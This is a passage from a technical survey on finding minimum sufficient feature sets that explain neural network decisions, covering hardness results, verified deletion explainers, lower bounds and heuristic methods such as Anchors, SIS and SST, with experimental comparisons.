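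Without monotonicity, Blanc, Koch and colleagues prove that the number of runs must grow exponentially with k. The reason can be seen in a classifier that outputs 1 exactly when 20 features, chosen at random from 10,000, match a random pattern of zeros and ones. Every input has a sufficient set of at most 20 features, and an input that does not match the pattern has one of size 1, because a single mismatched feature rules out class 1.

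An algorithm that can only run the classifier will almost always get class 0 as output. Each run has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the pattern, so 10,000 runs have about a 1% chance of finding a match. Without a match, the algorithm has almost no information about which features matter, and a guess of 20 features has at most a 2% chance of containing a mismatched one. It therefore fails at least 97% of the time.

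This classifier is a network with one hidden unit, and anyone who can read its weights can identify the 20 features immediately. The lower bound therefore applies to explainers that treat the network as a black box, as they must when a company offers a model only through an interface. The efficient algorithm does not cover large trained networks, which are generally not monotone unless their designers impose it, for example by allowing only non-negative weights.

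## Verified explainers and bounds for a single input

Most trained image classifiers fit none of these restricted cases. A verifier may still be able to prove that a set of features is sufficient for a single decision of such a network, and sometimes also that no much smaller set is sufficient.

### Removing features one at a time

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use a solver in this way to explain neural networks. They translate the network into linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit that records whether the unit is active. They then apply the deletion procedure described earlier. For each feature, the solver searches for an input of another class that matches the original input on all the other features still fixed. The feature stays fixed only if such an input exists.

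The final set is robustly sufficient over the region the queries covered. If the verifier is complete, meaning it always reaches an answer, the set is also irreducible.

Such a set can still be far larger than the minimum. The earlier three-feature example extends to

f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3 AND … AND xn)

at the all-ones input, with all binary inputs permitted. An explainer that tries x1 first frees it and must then keep the other n − 1 features, although {x1} is sufficient. With 784 features, that is 783 instead of 1.

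Any other order ends at {x1}, because once one of x2, …, xn is free, x1 has to stay and the rest can go. A random order therefore fails on this function with probability only 1/n. On any network, an order leads to a minimum set if it tries all the features outside that set first. But finding such an order amounts to finding the set, which is hard even with a perfect verifier. In practice, explainers rank the features with a heuristic and start with those that seem to matter least.

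### Lower bounds from contrastive sets

Every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each contrastive set. So if there are t contrastive sets and no two share a feature, every sufficient set has at least t features.

Suppose a classifier has 20 features and deletion returns 12 of them. A verifier finds that changing any one of features 1 to 5 can alter the class, and so can changing 6 and 7 together, 8 and 9 together, or 10 and 11 together. These are eight contrastive sets with no features in common, so the minimum is between 8 and 12. The returned set is therefore at most 12/8 = 1.5 times as large as the minimum, and may itself be a minimum set.

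Overlapping contrastive sets can improve the bound. Suppose that changing any two of features 12, 13 and 14 also alters the class. Any two of these three pairs share a feature, so counting disjoint sets adds only 1. But no single feature belongs to all three pairs, so a sufficient set must include at least two of the three features. The bound rises to 10 and the factor falls to 1.2.

In general, as with blocking sets for circuits, the bound is the size of the smallest set that shares a feature with every contrastive set found so far. When all the contrastive sets are known, the bound equals the minimum explanation size. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) uses this equality. If a set H shares a feature with every contrastive set, H is sufficient, because otherwise the features outside H would form a contrastive set that shares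 no feature with H.

Ignatiev and colleagues turn this into an exact algorithm. Each round finds a smallest set that shares a feature with every contrastive set found so far, then uses the solver to check whether that set is sufficient. If it is, it is a minimum sufficient set and the algorithm stops; otherwise, the solver's counterexample gives a new contrastive set. For f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1,1,1), the algorithm starts with the empty set, and the solver might return (0,0,1), which makes {1,2} contrastive. If the algorithm next tries {2}, the solver returns (0,1,0), which makes {1,3} contrastive. The smallest set that shares a feature with both is {1}, which is sufficient. The algorithm may need exponentially many rounds on a large network, but if it is stopped early, the size of the latest set is still a valid lower bound on the minimum.

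Deletion also produces contrastive sets, but they rarely give a good lower bound. Each time the explainer keeps a feature, the counterexample changes that feature and possibly many of the features already freed, so the sets tend to overlap. When deletion returns {x2, …, xn} in the example above, its counterexamples give the contrastive sets {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and so on. These sets prove that the explanation is irreducible, but they all contain x1, so the lower bound is only 1.

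### The gaps that Bassan and Katz measured

Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, run deletion and the search for a lower bound side by side, and describe the result as "a provable approximation of the global, minimum explanation". The search first tests each feature alone, which is usually quick because the verifier has to consider changes to only one feature. It then tests pairs, leaving out features that are already contrastive by themselves. The bound is

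(number of contrastive single features) + (size of the smallest set that meets every contrastive pair).

The second term is the size of a minimum vertex cover of the graph whose vertices are the features and whose edges are the contrastive pairs.

These findings also let deletion keep a contrastive single feature without a query. Once deletion has freed one member of a contrastive pair, it must keep the other. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the explainer sets the free features to their values in the counterexample and checks which other features can now change the class by themselves. It must keep those features too. These checks are fast because each one varies only a single feature.

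Bassan and Katz tested the method on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The networks had 784 inputs and two hidden layers, of 30 and 10 units, and free pixels could take any value. For each dataset they explained the 100 images on which the network was least confident, with a limit of one hour per image. The average ratio of explanation size to the lower bound was 1.61 for MNIST and 1.19 for Fashion-MNIST, although a table in the appendix gives 1.23 for Fashion-MNIST. All the Fashion-MNIST runs finished, in 141 seconds on average, but only 16% of the MNIST runs did. An unfinished run still gives a sufficient set, but the set may contain pixels that further queries would remove.

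These ratios may be too favorable because Bassan and Katz computed the vertex cover with the greedy algorithm described earlier, which can return twice as many features as necessary. If the contrastive pairs are {a,b}, {a,c} and {a,d}, it might return a and b, although a alone covers all three, so two would be too high for a lower bound. Counting the selected pairs instead of the returned features gives a valid bound because those pairs are disjoint. Bassan and Katz do not say whether they made this correction. If they did not, the proved ratios could be as high as 3.22 and 2.38, although the correction would be small if most of the bound came from single features.

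The choice of images probably also helps. Changing one or two pixels is more likely to alter the class of an image near a decision boundary, so small contrastive sets should be common there. Confidently classified images may have far fewer of them, and the same search would then prove a weaker bound.

This is compatible with the hardness theorems because the ratio is known only after the run, and nothing limits it in advance. The bound can be 0 even when a minimum set is easy to find. One example is a classifier over 100 binary features that outputs 1 when at least 50 of them are 1. At the all-ones input, any 50 features form a minimum set. Changing the class requires flipping at least 51 features, so no single feature or pair is contrastive and the bound is 0. Counting disjoint contrastive sets of any size raises it only to 1, since any two sets of 51 features out of 100 overlap. Bassan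 and Katz note that including larger contrastive sets eventually gives the exact minimum, but 784 pixels form about 307,000 pairs and far more triples.

They also tried explaining the decision by patches of neighboring pixels. All the MNIST runs then finished, in 115 seconds on average. The explanations were within a factor of 1.49 of the smallest set of patches, but the proved ratio to the smallest set of pixels rose to 5.13.

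### Faster complete verification

According to Bassan's lecture slides, *Formal XAI*, verifiers could handle fewer than 100 neurons in 2017 and about 10 million in 2023–2025. The size of networks for which explanations can be proved irreducible has grown far less. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, put the practical limit at 20 to 60 ReLU units. One explanation needs many verifier queries, and those near the end leave many features free. To prove irreducibility, the verifier must also find a counterexample for every feature kept in the explanation.

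Some recent work therefore reduces the computation the queries need without changing their answers. In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) first compute an interval for every unit, working from the input to the output. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, they free the feature without calling the solver. Otherwise, the intervals still simplify the solver's problem. A ReLU unit whose input is always positive acts as a linear function, and one whose input is never positive outputs 0, so neither needs a yes-or-no variable.

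In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) cut the range of a feature in half and query each half separately. A set of features is sufficient exactly when both halves pass, and more ReLU units have a fixed state within each half than over the full range. Slicing three features gives eight smaller problems, and the authors stop at three because each further feature doubles the number. They tested the method on tabular datasets with 9 to 25 features.

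| Technique | Dataset and hidden layers | Total time before | Total time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Digits, 6 layers of 12 units | 3,505 s | 376 s |
| Intervals | MNIST, 6 layers of 8 units | 9,171 s | 2,513 s |
| Intervals | MNIST, 4 layers of 8 units | 1,456 s | 2,444 s |
| Slicing three features | Heart-Statlog, 4 layers of 16 units | 3,318 s | 1,974 s |
| Slicing three features | Australian, 4 layers of 16 units | 6,156 s | 3,867 s |
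| Slicing three features | Hepatitis, 4 layers of 16 units | 463 s | 626 s |

The Digits times cover 180 inputs and the MNIST times 20, so the larger MNIST network still takes about two minutes per explanation. Both techniques can add more time than they save. Slicing slowed down every network with two hidden layers, and intervals did not help on the smaller MNIST network in the table. Both techniques return the same irreducible sets as plain deletion run in the same order, but neither paper reports the sizes of those sets.

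Another approach is to reuse work between verifier queries, which differ only in the features they fix. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) does this for sufficient sets. Its stated goal is to find a "smallest subset" of features, but its search, which resembles binary search, frees features based on the verifier's results. Like plain deletion, this does not by itself guarantee a minimum set.

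### What an incomplete verifier loses

On larger networks, a verifier usually has to stop at a time limit or rely on approximate bounds, so some queries go unanswered. An explainer that keeps a feature whenever this happens still returns a sufficient set, because it frees features only after a proof, but the set may not be irreducible.

A network adapted from an example by Gomes and colleagues shows how this happens. Let

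a = relu(x1 + x2) and b = relu(x1 − x2),

and let the two classes have scores a + b and a − b. Suppose x1 can range from 0.3 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.25. Then b is always at least 0.05, so the first class always wins and the empty set is sufficient. Now explain the input (0.7, 0.2) using intervals alone. With x1 fixed, they prove that x2 can be free. With both free, a lies between 0.5 and 0.95 and b between 0.05 and 0.5. The intervals allow the first score to be as low as 0.55 and the second as high as 0.9, which proves nothing. They treat a as if it could be low in one score and high in the other at the same time. The explainer therefore keeps x1, although no feature is needed.

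An incomplete verifier can also weaken the lower bound. Any contrastive set it finds is genuine, because a counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but the verifier may miss other contrastive sets. The explanation may therefore be larger and the lower bound smaller, but both remain valid.

De Palma and colleagues measured the effect on image classifiers with about 230,000 ReLU units, trained to be easier to verify. With a limit of 60 seconds per query and free pixels allowed to move by up to 0.25, deletion took about four hours per MNIST image and returned an average of 452 of the 784 pixels. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it took about seven hours per image and returned an average of 731 features. Each average covers only three images. The verifier never found a counterexample, so every feature in these sets was kept because a query timed out. The sets are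 sufficient, but the runs give no evidence that any particular feature is needed.

One proposed alternative leaves an undecided feature free in later queries but still counts it as part of the explanation. The larger search space makes counterexamples easier to find. On MNIST, the average explanation then had 457 pixels, 207 with a counterexample and 249 undecided, and the time fell to 74 minutes. On CIFAR-10, 467 of 733 features had a counterexample.

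A counterexample found this way may also change undecided features, which the final explanation fixes, so it does not prove that its feature is necessary. Suppose one undecided feature can change the class by itself, but the verifier timed out before finding this. When a later query frees that feature together with an irrelevant one, the verifier may find the change and record the irrelevant feature as decisive. De Palma and colleagues prove that their sets are irreducible when the verifier is complete, in which case no feature is undecided.

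### FAME and its distance to minimality

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate bounds to free many features at once. For each competing class, it computes a linear upper bound on that class's score minus the predicted class's score. Each feature contributes separately to a linear function, so the most it could add is easy to calculate. If the bound's value at x plus these maximum increases for all the features in a batch is at most 0 for every competing class, the whole batch can be freed.

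With two classes, sorting the features by contribution gives the largest batch that these bounds can prove safe to free. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues similarly sort by drop to find exact minimum sets for additive models. With more classes, choosing the largest batch is NP-hard, but in a single round a greedy rule came within nine features of the best batch on average. The bounds are loose when every feature can change, so FAME first considers regions where only a limited number of features change at once. It frees a batch, recomputes the bounds and repeats. On a convolutional MNIST network, repeating these steps reduced the average explanation from 190 pixels to 122.

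A second stage looks for more features to remove from the explanation. It uses adversarial attacks, which search for class-changing inputs, to identify features that must be kept, then passes the rest to VERIX+, an earlier deletion tool with a complete verifier. The table gives average explanation sizes and computation times. Free features could change by up to 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on GTSRB, a set of traffic sign images.

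| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME, first stage | FAME, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

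The networks are small. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten units each, and the convolutional ones have two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 20 units.

As with the additive models, irreducible sets can be much larger than the minimum here. On the convolutional MNIST network, FAME's final sets average 114 pixels, so the average minimum is at most 114. The irreducible sets from VERIX+ average 160 pixels, at least 1.4 times the average minimum. On the fully connected GTSRB network, VERIX+ gives smaller sets on average, so FAME's sets are larger than necessary there.

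Boumazouza and colleagues also report a "distance to minimality", which they define as the number of features in the first-stage set that are missing from the closest irreducible set. They give averages of 44 for the fully connected MNIST network and 104 for the convolutional one. These figures are hard to reconcile with the second stage, which removes on average fewer than one feature from the first network's sets and about nine from the second's. Their results table labels the same figures "candidate-set", so the figures probably count the features that attacks had not shown to be necessary, which would make them an upper limit on how many features the second stage could remove. Either way, the measure concerns an irreducible set, so a much smaller explanation could exist even if the distance were zero.

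The largest test used ResNet-2B, a residual network from a verification competition, on CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels. Free pixels could change by up to 2/255, and complete verification ran out of time or memory. A single round freed fewer than six pixels. Repeated rounds took about 32 minutes per image and freed 476 pixels on average, which leaves an explanation of about 548. For the full pipeline, which also tests the remaining pixels one by one, Boumazouza and colleagues report 241 free pixels, which leaves an explanation of 783. The extra tests cannot reduce the number of free pixels, so the two averages probably cover different images. Boumazouza and colleagues give no lower bound on the minimum explanation size for this network or any of the others they tested.

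## Heuristic explainers tested in experiments

Verifiers cannot yet handle most of the image and language models in use, so people turn to heuristic explainers, which work on large networks but give no guarantee on the size of the explanation.

### What the theorems imply for every fast explainer

Unless P = NP, for any polynomial-time explainer and any ε > 0, there are networks and inputs on which the explainer returns a set that is either not sufficient or more than n^(1−ε) times as large as the minimum. This is true for all three versions of sufficiency. There must be infinitely many such networks, because if there were only finitely many, an explainer could store the right answers for them.

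For explainers that use random sampling, the hardness result needs a stronger assumption, that NP is not contained in BPP, the randomised counterpart of P. Under that assumption, restarting the explainer doesn't help either. On the padded networks for baseline sufficiency, any sufficient set smaller than the padding reveals a satisfying setting of the formula, and running the network once confirms it. If an explainer found such a set in one attempt out of a thousand whenever one exists, a few thousand restarts would solve satisfiability.

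### How Anchors and SIS search

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for probabilistically sufficient sets of features, with a threshold of 0.95. The features are recognisable units, such as words or patches of an image, and those outside the set take random replacement values. The search starts from the empty set and adds one feature at a time. At each step it samples the most promising candidates more often and keeps the ten best sets. Among the sets that meet the threshold, it returns the one that applies to the most inputs, which tends to be short.

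The sampling guarantees, with high probability, that the returned set meets the threshold, but nothing limits the set's size. Suppose a classifier on 1,000 binary features outputs 1 exactly when x1 = x2, and fair coin flips set the free features. At the input of all ones, {1,2} is sufficient, but fixing only one of these features leaves the probability at 1/2, the same as fixing neither. The search therefore adds features at random until one of its ten sets includes feature 1 or 2. This takes about 50 rounds on average, so the search returns about 50 features instead of two.

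Long anchors also occur on real data. Ribeiro and colleagues show an income prediction with a probability of only 0.57 whose anchor uses nine of the person's twelve attributes. They attribute the anchor's length to the nearby decision boundary, but the search may also have missed a shorter anchor. Twelve attributes have only 4,096 subsets, so testing them all would show whether a shorter anchor exists.

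An explanation can be useful without being the smallest possible. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new inputs or answer "I don't know". Of the predictions they made, students got 93% to 100% right, depending on the task, after seeing one anchor, and 58% to 98% right after seeing one explanation from LIME, a method that gives each feature a weight.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, search in the opposite direction and use baseline sufficiency. Their method, SIS (sufficient input subsets), replaces features one by one with their average values in the data, each time choosing the feature whose replacement lowers the network's score least. Once it has replaced them all, it restores features in reverse order until the score passes a threshold. For 784 pixels, this takes about 308,000 runs of the network. SIS then looks for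 further sets among the unused features.

Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single feature from a set SIS returns makes it insufficient. Removing several features together might still leave a sufficient set, so the returned set may not be irreducible. The theorem of Bassan, Huang and Katz described earlier implies that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee irreducible sets for baseline sufficiency on all networks. For linear models, the first set SIS finds is a minimum set. Carter and colleagues don't extend this result to networks in general, and they consider assumptions such as submodularity inappropriate for learned functions.

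SIS can return a set far larger than the minimum, even on a network with one hidden layer. One example is the padded network for φ = u1 AND NOT u2 with 1,000 v-features, an input of all ones and replacement values of zero. Its score is 2w minus the number of failed clauses, where w is 1 if every v is 1 and 0 otherwise, and the class is 1 when the score is at least 0. The set {u1} is sufficient. SIS first replaces u2, which raises the score from 1 to 2. Replacing u1 would then lower the score to 1, while replacing any v would lower it to 0, so SIS replaces u1. After that, only the complete set of 1,000 v-features scores at least 0, and SIS returns it. SIS then stops because u1 and u2 together score −1, so it never finds {u1}.

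### Networks that output their own sets

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training a classifier to output a set along with its prediction. They call this sufficient subset training (SST). The network has an additional output for each feature, a number between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the set. During training, every input passes through the network twice. In the second pass, the features outside the set take replacement values. Training minimises

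prediction loss + λ · faithfulness loss + ξ · size loss.

The faithfulness loss is large when the second pass does not reproduce the first prediction, and the size loss is the sum of the feature scores. The replacement values are constant for baseline sufficiency and random for probabilistic sufficiency. For robust sufficiency, they come from an adversarial attack that takes small steps along the network's gradient to try to change the predicted class.

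The hardness theorems don't rule this out, because they are about explaining any given network, whereas SST shapes the network and its explanations together. But SST doesn't guarantee that the set for a new input will be sufficient or small. Training also takes longer. With the attack, it took about 80 hours on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 21 hours for ordinary training.

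For images, Bassan, Eliav and Gur used a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. They compared SST with Anchors, SIS and gradient search, which optimises a mask by gradient descent. They tested each set with an attack that could change each free pixel by up to 0.12. Each table cell gives the average set size as a share of the input, the share of sets that passed the test, and the average time per explanation.

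| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98%; 97.51%; 0.11 s | 20.88%; 86.47%; 0.8 s | 20.29%; 88.94%; 119 s |
| SIS | 2.35%; 98.08%; 4.3 s | 0.87%; 84.64%; 195 s | 0.15%; 77.32%; 262 s |
| Gradient search | 40.36%; 97.56%; 1.1 s | 60.70%; 92.41%; 15 s | 78.97%; 90.92%; 267 s |
| SST | 1.42%; 99.28%; 10⁻⁶ s | 12.99%; 90.43%; 10⁻⁵ s | 0.46%; 80.88%; 10⁻⁴ s |

SST is by far the fastest, and on MNIST its sets are also the smallest and pass most often. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, SIS returns smaller sets than SST, and gradient search returns sets that pass more often. With SST, classification accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST but fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

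The text experiments used the language model BERT on IMDB (film reviews) and SNLI (pairs of sentences whose logical relation the model must identify). One test replaced the free words with random words, and the other with BERT's mask token.

| Method | IMDB: size | IMDB: random words | IMDB: mask token | SNLI: size | SNLI: random words | SNLI: mask token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.12% | 89.10% | 39.60% | 10% | 35.24% | 40.24% |
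| Anchors, similar words | 1.16% | 89.14% | 23.37% | 18% | 28.55% | 33.94% |
| SIS | 22.57% | 88.97% | 97.89% | 12.74% | 44.84% | 49.29% |
| SST, trained with mask token | 28.96% | 75.70% | 98.05% | 39% | 44.81% | 95.88% |
| SST, trained with random words | 49.70% | 95.67% | 77.70% | 53.69% | 95.35% | 93.12% |

SST took about a millisecond per text, and the other methods took 15 to 161 seconds on average. Anchors did not finish within ten minutes on 20% of the film reviews. SST lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on both tasks, but its sets contained 29% to 54% of the text.

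### What the pass rates measure

The post-hoc methods explain ordinary networks, while SST explains networks trained to have small sufficient sets. A smaller set from SST may therefore mean that the network is easier to explain, not that the search is better.

SST also has an advantage when the test uses the same kind of replacement as its training. Anchors uses a target probability of 0.95 under its own replacements, but on SNLI only 35% of its sets pass the random-word test. SIS stops only when its set reaches the threshold with its own replacement values, yet on MNIST only 46% of its sets pass when the other pixels are set to black. The comparison probably ran SIS with different replacement values or a threshold too low to guarantee the class.

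In the cross-test on MNIST, the results depended heavily on the kind of replacement. Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained three networks, each with a different kind of replacement, and ran all three tests on the sets from each network.

| Replacement used in training | Set size | Attack | Random values | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1.42% | 99.28% | 99.32% | 11.82% |
| Random values | 0.65% | 98.85% | 99.11% | 8.16% |
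| Black | 23.69% | 98.91% | 98.38% | 96.52% |

Sets trained for robust sufficiency contain about 11 of the 784 pixels. They pass the attack test 99.28% of the time but the black-pixel test only 11.82% of the time. In the attack and random-value tests, every free pixel stays close to its original value, so the whole digit is still visible. Black replacement removes the digit except for those 11 pixels. With ten classes, a network that gave the same answer for every nearly black image would pass about 10% of the time. By this test, the 11 pixels give the network almost no information about the digit. The high pass rates on the other two tests may reflect the network's stability under small changes more than the choice of pixels.

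Passing the attack test doesn't prove robust sufficiency, because a stronger attack or a verifier might still find a change of class. SIS sets pass 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 77% on ImageNet with more than 99% of the pixels free, which is surprising because ordinary image classifiers usually change class under much weaker attacks when all pixels are free. The tables do not include the empty set's pass rate, which would show how much the chosen pixels contribute.

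Boumazouza and colleagues computed verified sets for MNIST, which averaged at least 114 pixels even though each free pixel could change by only 0.05. Their networks were different and lacked comparable training, so this doesn't show that sets of 11 pixels are insufficient. But it is a reason to want a proof before accepting such small sets as robust.

A comparison in *EXP-CAM* (2025) has a similar problem. The paper's heuristic keeps 1–2% of the pixels of an MNIST image while preserving the predicted class and the network's confidence. The paper contrasts these sets with much larger abductive explanations, the usual name for irreducible robust sets. Abductive explanations must preserve the predicted class under every permitted change to the other pixels, so they would probably be larger even if both methods found minimum sets.

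These experiments show which method returns smaller sets and how often the sets pass a particular test. Nobody computed the minimum or a lower bound, so the results don't show how close any set is to the minimum. If one method returns 20 features and another returns 40 on the same network, the minimum could be 19 or 1.

The sizes of SST's sets also depend heavily on training settings. When Bassan, Eliav and Gur varied only the step size of the attack on CIFAR-10, the average size ranged from 7.2% to 19.7% of the input, while the pass rate stayed between 89% and 91%. As the weight ξ on size approached zero on MNIST, the sets settled at half the input. Bassan and colleagues think this happens because the feature scores start at random values and then barely change, leaving about half above the threshold of 0.5.

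### Comparisons with a known minimum

In 2026, two sets of experiments compared the outputs of other explainers with exact minimum sets, using networks whose structure makes the minimum computable. In the tests of additive models by Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, described earlier, deletion returned sets that were too large, while sampling returned sets smaller on average than the minimum. A set smaller than the minimum can't be sufficient, so researchers who know the minimum can also identify explanations that are too small.

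Refaeli and colleagues extended the comparison to models whose score is a sum of parts that each read one or two features. If few features interact, one can divide the features into small groups so that no part reads from two groups. A verifier bounds how far each group can lower the score for every choice of its free features. An optimisation solver then finds a minimum robust set, which is the smallest set that keeps the total drop within the allowed limit. The table shows average set sizes as a share of all features when each free feature may move by up to 0.1.

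| Dataset | Minimum set | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 19.5% | 25.7% | 23.7% |
| Bike Sharing | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.7% |
| Breast Cancer | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| California Housing | 15.7% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| COMPAS | 19.7% | 31.5% | 23.7% |
| Diabetes | 8.8% | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| German Credit | 31.3% | 66.3% | 54.8% |
| Heart Disease | 18.9% | 24.5% | 24.9% |
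| HELOC | 21.1% | 55.2% | 62.3% |

On most datasets, the average explanation size after deletion is less than 1.5 times the average minimum. HELOC has the largest gap, with ratios of 2.6 and 3.0, where returning every feature would give a ratio of only 4.7. Part of the gap may come from unfinished runs, because deletion on HELOC took more than 50 minutes on average and many runs probably reached a time limit.

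For models in which every pair of features interacts, Refaeli and colleagues minimise explanation size under a stricter condition that lets a shared free feature take different values in different parts of the sum. The resulting sets are sufficient but not necessarily minimum. On five of the nine datasets, deletion in one of the two orders gave smaller sets on average.

None of these experiments included Anchors, SIS or SST. An exact comparison would be feasible for baseline sufficiency with 20 features, since there are about one million subsets and testing each takes one run of the network.

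### Whether trained networks are easier

The hard networks in the proofs are built by hand from formulas, so networks trained on data might be much easier to explain. For comparison, satisfiability is NP-complete, but modern solvers handle many large formulas that arise in practice.

Wäldchen and colleagues call their theorem a worst-case result. Bassan, Eliav and Gur give a similar caveat about running times in practice, but add that many heuristics, including Anchors and SIS, still scale poorly and rely on strong assumptions. For example, some greatly reduce the number of features first, or consider only inputs that the network classifies by a wide margin.

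In 2019, members of the same group as Wäldchen had already used the hardness result to justify a heuristic. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, give each feature a relevance score s between 0 and 1 and mix its value x with random noise n:

y = s·x + (1 − s)·n.

One heuristic gives each input variable a score and uses gradient descent to minimise the expected squared change in the network's output plus a penalty on the sum of the scores. To estimate the expected change without sampling, it treats the values in each layer as normally distributed and passes their means and variances to the next layer. Its reported results on two image datasets are better than those of established methods, especially for small sets. But a cut-off must be chosen to turn the scores into a set, the normal distribution is only an approximation,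 and gradient descent may stop far from the best solution.

The usual reply to the objection is that nobody has identified a property of trained networks that guarantees easy instances. Work from 2026 qualifies this by showing that additive structure and sparse interactions make a minimum set much easier to find, given a good verifier. However, these properties come from the architecture, not from training. Refaeli and colleagues also checked the sparsity assumption on interactions that a program had detected in the data, but their guarantee still requires a model built from those interactions. There seems to be no comparable result for ordinary convolutional networks or language models.

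The experiments with known minima give the objection some support, because deletion usually came fairly close to the minimum on trained networks. But they used small tabular models with a restricted structure and can't show how the ratio grows with the number of features. When Refaeli and colleagues allowed interactions among four features on Bike Sharing, accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0%, but their method no longer solved every case.

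The comparison with satisfiability is also weaker than it looks, because anyone can quickly check a satisfying assignment once a solver finds it. With a fixed baseline, one can quickly check that a set is sufficient, but not that it is close to the minimum size. Users might therefore be unable to tell whether an explainer does well on large trained networks unless they also compute a lower bound for the input in question.
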